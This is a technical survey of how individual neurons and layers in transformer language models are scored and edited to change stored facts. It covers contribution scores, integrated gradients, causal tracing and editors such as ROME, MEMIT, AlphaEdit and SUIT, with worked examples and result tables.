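The contribution score brings in the answer. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of a token $t$ splits (leaving aside the final rescaling) into one term for each neuron, plus terms for attention and for the initial embedding. With $e_t$ for the token's row in the unembedding matrix, the term for neuron $i$ is

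$$c_i(t) = a_i\,(e_t \cdot v_i)$$

or its activation times the push that its output weights give to the token. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, derive the score in this way and rank the neurons of all layers together. Computing it takes no gradients, so it is cheap. Had the neuron been silent, its term would be missing from the logit, so the score measures roughly what deleting the neuron would do. It is only a rough measure because it covers the direct path alone.

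Integrated gradients also count the effects that pass through later layers. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, let $P(z)$ be the probability of the correct answer when neuron $i$ has the activation $z$. They raise the activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, take the gradient of $P$ at each step, and add the gradients up. This approximates

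$$\text{Attr}_i = a_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha\, a_i)\, d\alpha = P(a_i) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score equals the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. A single gradient at the actual activation can miss most of that drop. Suppose a neuron lowers the margin by $4\tanh(a/2)$, the levelling-off curve used earlier, and has an activation of 4. Setting it to zero would change the margin by 3.86, but gradient times activation gives only 0.57 because the curve is almost flat at 4.

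For one neuron, it would be simpler to set its activation to zero and read off the new probability. The integral saves work when a whole layer is scaled at once, because a single gradient computation then gives a value for every neuron in the layer. Dai and colleagues probably did this, although their formula describes one neuron at a time. They needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, far too little for the 6.6 million separate gradient computations the formula would require. If they did scale whole layers, the scores in a layer add up to the effect of silencing the whole layer, and each score is one neuron's share of that effect.

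Both of these scores describe what a neuron is doing now, whereas an edit depends on what the neuron could be made to do. Consider four invented neurons on the prompt about Tom:

| Neuron | Activation | Push on "boy" | Push on "girl" | Contribution to "boy" | Contribution to margin | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on most text | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to children | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
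| Favours male words | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Favours female words, silent here | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Ranking by activation puts the neuron that is active on most text first. Ranking by contribution to "boy" selects the neuron that responds to children, which raises "girl" just as much. To find the neuron that favours male words, one has to subtract the contribution to "girl" from the contribution to "boy". The smallest activation change needed to edit the concept through a single neuron is to the silent neuron, because it has the highest sensitivity, even though deleting it would change nothing. The smallest weight change is through the neuron that is active on most text, but it would also affect most other prompts.

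The contribution score and the integrated gradient have an advantage over raw activation because rescaling a gated neuron doesn't change either score, but can change the neuron's rank by activation.

### Four neurons per fact

Dai and colleagues applied their method to BERT-base in 2021, using 27,738 facts such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), with almost nine phrasings per relation on average. A neuron can score highly on one phrasing because it responds to the wording, so they filtered the neurons across prompts. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the top score, then kept only those that passed on most of the phrasings. The required share started at 70%, and they adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average was 4.13. The finding that a fact has about four "knowledge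 neurons" is therefore largely a result of how they set the threshold.

The baseline used the same procedure with activation as the score and selected an average of 3.96 neurons per fact. Two facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92 of these neurons, or about half, but only 0.09 when integrated gradients was the score.

Setting the neurons found with integrated gradients to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for the most active neurons. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31%, while doubling those of the most active neurons lowered it by 1.3%. The zeroing test is partly circular because the researchers had selected the neurons for the effect of zeroing them on similar prompts. In a better test, which used text from the web, the selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that contained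 both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, compared with 0.019 on passages with only the subject and −0.018 on random passages. The most active neurons averaged 2.47, 2.31 and 2.24 on the same three kinds of passage. Because the neurons found with integrated gradients are more selective, editing their weights is less likely to affect unrelated prompts.

To update a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the output vector of each selected neuron:

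$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \lambda_1 t + \lambda_2 t'$$

Here $t$ is the embedding of the old answer, $t'$ the embedding of the new one, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 8$. To protect other facts, they first dropped any neuron shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. They drew ten known facts for each relation and, for each fact, a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. The edit displaced the old answer in 48.5% of cases and made the new one the top prediction in 34.4%. The same update to an equal number of random neurons displaced the old answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new one.

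Random neurons are a weaker control than they seem, because many are nearly inactive on a given prompt, so a weight edit through them does little. They are also spread over all twelve layers, while most of the knowledge neurons were in the top layers, where a change passes through little further processing. The most active neurons would have been a stricter control. Their average activation on passages about the fact was five times as high, so the same update would have added about five times as much to the residual stream.

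The update also has a fixed size, whether the fact is easy or hard to overturn. If the two embeddings are equally long and at right angles, every output vector changes by about eight times the length of an embedding. A change along $t' - t$ would move the margin equally far with 79% of the length, treating the embeddings as the rows of the unembedding matrix. The extra weight on $t'$ still makes sense if the new answer has to outrank the whole vocabulary and not only the old answer.

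In a separate test, Dai and colleagues erased whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Erasing the place-of-birth relation roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 1,450 to 2,996 for that relation, and raised it by 1% for other relations. Erasing citizenship raised perplexity by only 37% for that relation and 4% for others. A score based on deletion is better suited to erasing a relation than to replacing one answer with another.

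### Editing one token into another

Two years later, Pan, Cao and colleagues made an edit much closer to turning "boy" into "girl". They used LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which can describe pictures because they connect an image encoder to a language model. For each noun in a caption, they ranked the language model's neurons by contribution score. They compared the result with the most active neurons and with an earlier gradient-based method.

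For the word "church" in a LLaVA caption, the output vectors of the top three neurons by contribution score decoded to words like "church", "Kirche", "religious" and "Bishop". Those of the most active neurons decoded mostly to punctuation and fragments. Over 1,000 images, the similarity in meaning between the noun and the decoded words, measured by BERTScore, was 0.794 for neurons chosen by contribution and 0.236 for the most active neurons. In InstructBLIP the gap was smaller, 0.726 against 0.626. The definition of the contribution score favours this result, because one of its two factors is how strongly the output vector points towards the noun. The overlap in top neurons between images is more informative. For common nouns, more than 20% of the top 100 neurons in LLaVA recurred across five different images, and in InstructBLIP the share was mostly above 40%.

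They then added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. With noise on the neurons for "sky", LLaVA produced a fluent caption that no longer mentioned the sky. With noise on those for "branches", it produced gibberish. The same noise on five random neurons left the caption unchanged. The noise was large: its standard deviation was 0.5 in every coordinate, which gives a vector of 5,000 coordinates a length of about 35.

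To replace the noun with a chosen word, they optimized a change $\Delta w$ to each neuron's output vector $w$ separately. With $a$ for the neuron's activation, the loss is

$$L(\Delta w) = a\,(w + \Delta w)\cdot(e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}) + \beta\,\|\Delta w\|_2$$

The first term is the part of the old-minus-new logit difference that comes directly from this neuron, and the second is a penalty on the size of the edit. The loss looks like a compromise between flipping the answer and keeping the edit small, but it has no such balance point. Write $d$ for $e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}$. The best direction for $\Delta w$ is along $d$ (or against it, if the activation is negative), and for a change of length $r$ in that direction

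$$L(r) = \text{constant} - r\,\big(|a|\,\|d\| - \beta\big)$$

The loss is linear in the length of the edit. If $|a|\,\|d\|$ is greater than $\beta$, the loss keeps falling as the edit grows. If it is smaller, the best edit is no edit at all. A nonzero finite edit minimizes the loss only when the two are equal, and then every length is equally good.

In practice the size of the edit depends on when the optimizer stops. With plain gradient descent from a change of zero, learning rate $\eta$ and $T$ steps, the length is about

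$$\eta\, T\,\big(|a|\,\|d\| - \beta\big)$$

In the earlier example, the neuron has an activation of 4, a margin of 3 and $\|d\| = 1.5$, and the smallest weight edit has a norm of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the edit reaches that norm after about ten steps. After a thousand steps, its norm is about a hundred times larger than necessary. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 would keep its original weights, because $0.1 \times 1.5$ is less than $\beta$.

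Squaring the norm would give the loss a proper minimum, at a length of $|a|\,\|d\|/2\beta$, but $\beta$ would still have to be tuned to make this length just enough to flip the answer. It would be better to stop rewarding the edit once the margin reaches zero, as Carlini and Wagner's penalty does. Even with the unsquared norm, the loss then falls as the edit grows until the words tie, and rises afterwards, so its minimum is exactly the smallest edit, provided that $\beta$ is below $|a|\,\|d\|$.

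The direction of the edit is less of a problem. When $\beta$ is small, gradient descent changes each output vector in proportion to its neuron's activation. Dividing the edit among several neurons this way requires the smallest weight change for a given effect on the direct path. One could therefore keep the direction that Pan, Cao and colleagues found and shorten the edit by bisection until it only just succeeds. Their loss can't be used to find that length, because it doesn't include the full model's margin.

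In their examples, the edits do change the noun. Both models originally described a picture as a white cat sleeping in a tree. After edits towards other nouns, InstructBLIP wrote "a white monkey sleeping in a tree" and "a white food sleeping in a tree". LLaVA, edited towards "clock", repeated the word three times in one caption, as one might expect from an edit larger than necessary. They also edited "bird" to "cat" in LLaVA using a picture of a bird on a beach. LLaVA then described a different picture, of a bird in a puddle, as a cat in a puddle, and its caption for a river scene without birds did not change. These are selected examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

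### Learned edits and thousands of facts

*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same contribution score in FiNE, a method for editing facts. For every token of the old answer, FiNE selects the $k$ neurons that contribute most to it, then combines these sets. It then learns a vector to add to each selected neuron's output weights. The loss rewards the new answer and penalizes both repeating it and changing the model's predictions earlier in the prompt, but has no term for the length of the change. To protect fluency, FiNE does not edit the last few layers, even though the contribution score best approximates the effect of deleting a neuron there.

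The results below are for counterfactual edits on GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. Locality, measured on two tests, is the percentage of unrelated answers that stayed the same. A lower fluency score means more repetition. ROME and its multi-layer successor MEMIT change whole matrices.

| Method | Edit success | Locality, first test | Locality, second test | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
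| No edit | 21.5 | – | – | 612.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 18.1 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 580.0 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 600.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 53.2 | 40.7 | 591.6 |
| FiNE | 99.8 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 545.7 |

FiNE matches ROME and MEMIT on success and disturbs fewer other answers, with some loss of fluency. The knowledge neuron method preserves other answers well, but this is of little use because it scores lower on success than the model did before any edit. Like FiNE, it alters the output weights of selected neurons, but the two methods differ in how they choose the neurons and how they compute the change, so these results don't show which difference made FiNE succeed. The locality scores also barely measure damage to facts about other people and places, because almost all the locality prompts keep the subject and change the relation, and under 1% ask about a different subject.

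Errors also accumulate when someone edits the same model again and again. In 2025, Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, tried to limit this with a method called NMKE, which confines each update to selected neurons. Their score amplifies what a neuron writes by a factor $\lambda$ and measures how much this raises the log-probability of the answer:

$$\text{Imp}_i = \log p(y \mid x + \lambda\, a_i v_i) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

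They compute both probabilities by multiplying the vectors directly by the unembedding matrix, so the score, like the contribution score, leaves out later layers. Their equation then equates this with a difference of softmax outputs, which is a different quantity. The score measures the effect of strengthening a neuron instead of deleting it.

NMKE selects a neuron if its score is positive on many of the prompts in a batch or very high on at least one. The number of neurons selected varies with the entropy of the scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over the layer and low when a few neurons dominate. NMKE selects a larger share of the layer when the entropy is higher. The number also depends partly on the researchers' choice of constants for converting entropy into a share.

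Neurons that score high on every prompt should be interpreted with care, because the model may need them to produce any sensible answer. In Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues silenced the ten highest-scoring neurons among those active across biology and chemistry tasks. Accuracy on college biology questions fell from 37.5% to 4.17%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the model produced brackets and corrupted symbols instead of answers. Silencing ten neurons specific to the biology task lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. A large deletion effect therefore doesn't by itself show that a neuron holds the knowledge in question.

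For the edits themselves, NMKE takes over the optimization of AlphaEdit, a method that updates whole matrices, and applies its neuron mask to the update. This makes the comparison between the two fairly direct. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with facts from the question-answering benchmark ZsRE, the scores out of 1 were:

| Number of edits | AlphaEdit, success | AlphaEdit, locality | NMKE, success | NMKE, locality |
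|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

For a handful of edits, the mask slightly reduces success. Its benefit appears after many edits, when AlphaEdit's changes have built up. After 1,500 edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit scored zero on tests of mathematics and programming. However, the mask both selects neurons by their scores and reduces the number of weights that each edit can change. Comparing it with a random mask of the same size would separate the benefit of choosing the right neurons from the benefit of changing fewer weights.

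## Choosing where to edit by causal tracing

Activation and contribution scores describe a model's behaviour on a single prompt, while causal tracing compares several runs, some on a corrupted prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model recalls facts. They then used the results to choose which layer their weight editor, ROME, would change.

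### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, Meng and colleagues let the model process this prompt and saved every internal state. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject, which usually makes the model lose the answer. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that at one layer and one token position the saved clean state replaces the damaged one. The later layers then carry on from there. For an answer $o$, the indirect effect of that state is

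$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

and the total effect of the noise is $P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 and the last token of the subject raised that probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Restoring states in the last layers at the final position also had strong effects, which is less surprising because the model computes its answer from them.

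Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of feed-forward blocks and attention separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. A result for "layer 17" in a trace of feed-forward blocks therefore refers to a band of ten layers around it. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward blocks and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve the model's information about a subject, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.

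Some cases differ from the average. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the state that mattered most was at "Mitsubishi", not at the last token. The results also depend on strong noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. With much weaker noise, the total effect was too small for them to tell the states apart.

### The same procedure with Tom and Anna

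To trace gender, one can replace the noise with a second name. The researcher runs the model on "Anna was a cheerful little" and saves its states, then runs it on "Tom was a cheerful little" and copies in one state from Anna's run. Anna's prompt serves as the clean run for the answer "girl", and Tom's prompt as the corrupted one. This is activation patching, and it is simplest if the two names have the same number of tokens, so that the positions match. The natural measure is the fall in the margin:

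$$E = m_{\text{Tom}} - m_{\text{Tom, with one state from Anna}}$$

If the margin is 3 on Tom's prompt and −3 on Anna's, the total effect is 6. A state with an effect of 3 recovers half of it and makes the two words tie. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) divide each effect by the total effect to compare models that respond differently to noise.

Swapping names is more specific than adding noise. Strong noise on "Tom" removes most of the information the model can use from the name, including that it is a name. Swapping in "Anna" still gives the model a name but changes the gender, along with any other associations that differ between the two names. Averaging over many pairs of names would reduce the influence of those other differences.

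Causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues published it, selects a layer and a token position but not neurons. The layer it selects can also change with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts for one fact don't show how common such shifts are, but a method that edits a single layer would have to choose among these layers.

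### Down to single neurons

Causal mediation analysis, the statistical method behind tracing, splits the effect of an input into parts that pass through different intermediate variables, which can be as small as single neurons. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, measured the effect of individual feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small and medium on 1,000 facts. They added noise to the whole prompt, restored one neuron's clean activation, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. About 1% of neurons had a clearly positive effect. Most had almost none, and a few made the right answer less likely.

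Even the strongest effects are tiny. In Zhou and colleagues' plot for "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the scale ends at about 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points. The selected neurons matter more than the others, but none comes close to restoring the answer on its own.

Many of these neurons seem to be tied to a relation more than to a particular fact. In GPT-2 small, the two neurons selected most often for a given relation were selected, on average, for 99.4% and 98.7% of the facts with that relation. Relations with similar meanings, such as "created by" and "developed by", also shared neurons. This is probably partly because Zhou and colleagues added noise to the whole prompt. That destroys the relation as well as the subject, so a neuron can score highly by restoring the relation. Swapping only the subject's name would avoid this.

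Neuron-level tracing with a pair of prompts can also find neurons that activation and contribution scores miss. In the earlier example of four neurons, the one that favours female words had zero activation on Tom's prompt, and therefore zero contribution. Suppose its activation is 0.8 on Anna's prompt. At a sensitivity of 2.0, copying that activation into Tom's run lowers the margin by about 1.6.

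To edit a fact, Zhou and colleagues fine-tune the input and output weights of the selected 1% of neurons and freeze the rest of the model. They call the method TNF-DA. Because the selected neurons are used for many facts with the same relation, the training data include prompts about other subjects with that relation, and the loss penalizes any change in the model's predictions on those prompts. Testing every neuron takes too long in a large model, so they test only the neurons whose activation changes most under noise, relative to its clean value. Dividing by the clean value favours neurons whose activation is near zero on the clean prompt.

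The method was tested on 2,000 counterfactual edits to GPT-2 XL. The last column gives the percentage of facts about similar subjects that the edits left unchanged.

| Method | Success | Success on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNF-DA | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| TNF-DA with random neurons | 94.5 | 66.0 | 32.1 |
| TNF-DA with unrelated training prompts | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
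| ROME | 99.6 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| MEMIT | 90.2 | 76.4 | 96.0 |

Random neurons worked nearly as well for making the edit itself, so its success is weak evidence that the method chose the right neurons. The choice mattered much more for paraphrases and neighbouring facts. Training also converged more slowly with random neurons, which suggests that they needed larger changes, but Zhou and colleagues report the number of training steps, not the norm of the change. TNF-DA also edits far more than a handful of neurons, since 1% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 feed-forward neurons is about 3,000.

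### How ROME turns a location into an edit

ROME (2022) uses the average causal trace to choose where to edit. In GPT-2 XL, it edits the second matrix $W$ of the feed-forward block in layer 18. The edit uses a key $k_*$, which is the average of the activations at the last subject token over several random prefixes.

Next, Meng and colleagues find the new output $v_*$ by replacing the block's output at the last subject token with a vector $z$ and adjusting $z$ by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to what the model predicts after the subject's name and the words "is a". This term is meant to keep an edit that moves the Space Needle to another city from also changing what kind of thing the model describes it as.

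The size of $v_*$ is limited by a small weight decay and by stopping the search after 20 steps or once the loss reaches 0.05. But these limits don't ensure that $v_*$ is the nearest vector that works. A loss of 0.05 implies a probability of about 95% for the new answer. If that answer is "girl", then "boy" has a probability of at most 5%, and the margin is at most −2.9. Starting from a margin of 3, the search would lower it by about twice as much as a tie requires.

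The final step writes the new pair into the matrix. Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the change in output that the edit must produce, and let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ already fits its old keys and values as well as any matrix can. Under that assumption, their problem is equivalent to

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = r$$

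where $\|\Delta K\|^2$ is the total squared change in the block's output on ordinary text. It equals $\text{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top})$ with $C = KK^{\top}$, which they estimate from 100,000 activation vectors computed on Wikipedia. The solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}, \qquad \|\Delta K\| = \frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}}$$

The update has rank one because it is the product of a column and a row. It is the smallest weight change that produces $r$ when size is weighted by the statistics of past inputs. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the update's norm would be $\|r\|/\|k_*\|$, which matches the formula for the plain L2 norm of a weight edit.

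The weighting can change the edit considerably. Suppose that a block has two neurons with activations of 2 and 1 at the subject. On ordinary text, their activations are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 4 and 0.1. For a required change $r$ of length 1, the two norms give these edits:

| Quantity minimized | Change to neuron 1's output vector | Change to neuron 2's output vector | Plain L2 norm | Typical change in output on other text |
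|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 norm | $0.40\,r$ | $0.20\,r$ | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| ROME's weighted norm | $0.05\,r$ | $0.91\,r$ | 0.91 | 0.30 |

ROME's edit is twice as long but disturbs other outputs less than half as much, because it mostly uses the rarely active neuron. The weighted norm also avoids the problem of arbitrary scaling, because it measures changes in the block's output, which rescaling a neuron does not affect.

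ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in almost all of 7,500 counterfactual edits to GPT-2 XL, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompts were paraphrased. Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers, roughly where the average trace had peaked. They took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

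### Later constraints: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to write thousands of facts into a model at once. Tracing in GPT-J implicated a range of feed-forward blocks, so MEMIT edits all of layers 3 to 8. It also relaxes ROME's condition that the edited matrix must map each new key exactly to its new value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two objectives. In each layer, MEMIT minimizes

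$$\|\Delta K\|^2 + \|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts and $R$ the desired changes in output. For one fact and one layer, the solution is ROME's update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, with $s = k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$. It therefore falls short of the target, and by more if the subject's key resembles common inputs. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, so later layers can make up part of the shortfall.

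MEMIT divides the change evenly over the layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes are more robust. If a weight change of a given size had the same effect in each of six layers, and the effects added up, an even split would reduce the total norm by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4. If it had a larger effect in some layers, the smallest edit would put more of the change there. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the right answer for 96.7% of them with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied one fact at a time.

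MEMIT also limits the size of the target more directly. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), its settings for GPT-J cap the change in the residual stream at 0.75 times the length of the original vector. That paper uses a cap of 0.9 for LLaMA. The cap prevents extreme changes, but a change below it can still be much longer than necessary.

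ROME and MEMIT discourage changes to old outputs. *AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to rule them out by confining the update to the null space of the keys that belong to knowledge worth preserving. A weight change in that space has no effect on those keys. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give the full formula, which for a single first edit reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(Pk)^{\top}}{1 + \|Pk\|^2}$$

where $P$ projects the key $k$ onto the null space. Only the part of the key that survives the projection can carry the edit. To produce $r$ in full, the weight change would need a plain L2 norm of at least $\|r\|/\|Pk\|$. If the projection leaves a quarter of the key's length, the smallest edit is four times as long as it would be without the constraint. Protecting other facts can thus make an edit larger by the plain norm.

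Park and colleagues argue that constraining $\Delta$ leaves too much freedom in the key and in the target. Their method, SUIT, restricts both. For the key, they collect the activation vectors of 10,000 entities, find the directions that account for most of their combined squared length, and remove those directions, aiming to keep only what is specific to the entity. However, the removed directions may include some along which entities differ strongly, as well as those they share.

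For the target, SUIT learns two unit vectors in the residual stream, $w_1$ for the new answer and $w_2$ for the old one, and swaps how much of each the vector $h$ contains:

$$\delta' = (h \cdot w_2 - h \cdot w_1)(w_1 - w_2)$$

If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are at right angles, this is a reflection, so $h$ keeps its length. Applying it to Tom would roughly swap the support for "boy" and "girl". If nothing else affected the two words, the margin would go from 3 to −3, again twice the change needed for a tie. Park and colleagues report that SUIT preserves other knowledge much better than AlphaEdit on LLaMA3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, without making the edits less successful. That supports restricting an edit to a few directions, although the size of $\delta'$ depends on what $h$ already contains, not on the smallest change that would be enough.

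### Does the trace predict where editing works?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one with a window of five layers, and then edited it separately at each of nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to edit at the layers where its trace is strong.

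At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. In regressions over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

Tracing measures how well the model recovers its original answer, so replacing that answer may have been the wrong task. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, using MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning as well as ROME. For each task, the table gives a method for which tracing added the most.

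| Task | What the edit does | Method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Inserts a false answer | Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | Produces the answer that the model gave under noise | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact erasure | Lowers the true answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact amplification | Raises the true answer | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
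| Fact forcing | Raises the true answer on a noisy prompt | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The largest gain was 3.2 percentage points, for fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and the same answer as tracing. Hase and colleagues got similar results when they set states to zero instead of restoring them, and when they used only the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

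One weakness of the main comparison is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and most of the variance that "layer" explains is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. Success on paraphrased prompts varied more, but tracing still raised the explained variance only from 27.9% to 30.3%, so the high scores can't account for the whole result.

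Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model builds up in other layers. In their view, tracing shows which states carry a fact during a run, but not where an edit would work best. They do credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other positions.

More recent work supports a similar, limited use of tracing. Park and Jo traced Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order rather than left to right. In all four, the trace peaked in the early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the last subject token. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token. They succeeded over a broad range of layers, but the best range only overlapped with the traced one and didn't match it, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them out. This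 retest again compares averages, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a fact's own trace is little help in choosing where to edit it. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, still describe tracing as a standard way to identify the critical layers.

### From a tracing effect to a bound on cost

The following derivation is original to this report. It suggests why a trace can be informative about some sites but still predict edit success poorly.

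Suppose that tracing uses the prompts about Tom and Anna, and that the effect $E$ is the fall in the boy/girl margin. Let $S$ be the neurons restored at one site, and let $D$ be the list of their activations on Anna's prompt minus their activations on Tom's. For small differences, the effect is the sensitivity times the restored difference, summed over the neurons:

$$E \approx g \cdot D$$

Researchers already use this approximation, under the name attribution patching, to avoid a separate run for every state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|E|$ is at most $\|g\|\,\|D\|$. The minimum edit norm is about $m/\|g\|$, so

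$$N(S) \lesssim \frac{m\,\|D\|}{|E|}$$

The bound also follows from scaling. If adding $D$ lowers the margin by $E$, then adding $(m/E)\,D$ lowers it by $m$, and the length of that change is the right-hand side of the bound. When $E$ is negative, the scaled change points in the opposite direction to $D$.

In the earlier example with a margin of 3 and sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0, the minimum edit norm is 1.2. The same two neurons can produce very different traces, depending on how their activations differ between the two prompts:

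| Restored difference $D$ | Length of $D$ | Effect $E$ | Upper bound on cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| (2.0, −1.0) | 2.24 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| (2.0, −1.5) | 2.5 | 0 | none | 1.2 |

If a small difference in activations has a strong effect, a small edit will work. A weak effect may mean that the sensitivities are low and the edit must be large, but it may also mean that the activations barely differ between the two prompts, or differ in directions unrelated to gender. In the last row, the two neurons' effects cancel, so tracing shows no effect at a site where a small edit would work.

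The bound holds exactly only if the margin is linear in the activations. If restoring $D$ already brings the margin to zero or below, no approximation is needed, because the restoration is itself an edit of norm $\|D\|$ that reaches a tie. If $D$ has to be scaled up several times, the margin may level off before it reaches zero, and then the bound can fail.

The results of Hase and colleagues are compatible with this, but they don't test it. Their traces measured the probability of the true answer on a noisy prompt. Four of their five editing tasks used a clean prompt, and two of those four also raised the probability of a different answer, so the sensitivities for tracing and editing differed. The fifth task, fact forcing, used the same input and answer as tracing, and tracing helped most there. They also measured whether edits succeeded, not how large they had to be, and ROME can succeed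 even at a site that needs a large change. A more direct test would compare $|E|/\|D\|$ at each site with the norm of the smallest edit that works there. If the derivation is right, sites with a high ratio should nearly always need only a small edit, while sites with a low ratio could need a small or a large one.

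## Changing activations while the model runs

Causal tracing edits activations, since each restoration overwrites some of them during a run. Researchers also set activations to zero, multiply them by a factor, or add an offset to them. Only some of these four operations can yield a minimum edit norm.

### Four operations on the same neurons

Take the running example again, with a margin of 3, sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0, and activations of 0.5 and 1.2 on Tom's prompt. Suppose that the activations on Anna's prompt are higher by 0.4 and 0.3. In the linear approximation, the operations have these effects:

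| Operation | Change to neuron $i$ | Change in the example | Norm | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $-a_i$ | (−0.50, −1.20) | 1.30 | 6.15 |
| Scaling by $\alpha = 2$ | $(\alpha - 1)\,a_i$ | (0.50, 1.20) | 1.30 | −0.15 |
| Patching from Anna's prompt | $a_i^{\text{Anna}} - a_i$ | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| Adding the smallest offset | $\delta_i$ | (0.72, 0.96) | 1.20 | 0 |

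Zeroing and patching each allow only one change to the activations, so the norm of the change can't be adjusted. In this example, zeroing moves the output in the wrong direction, because both neurons push it toward "girl", and patching doesn't move it far enough. When such an edit succeeds, its norm is only an upper bound on $N(S)$.

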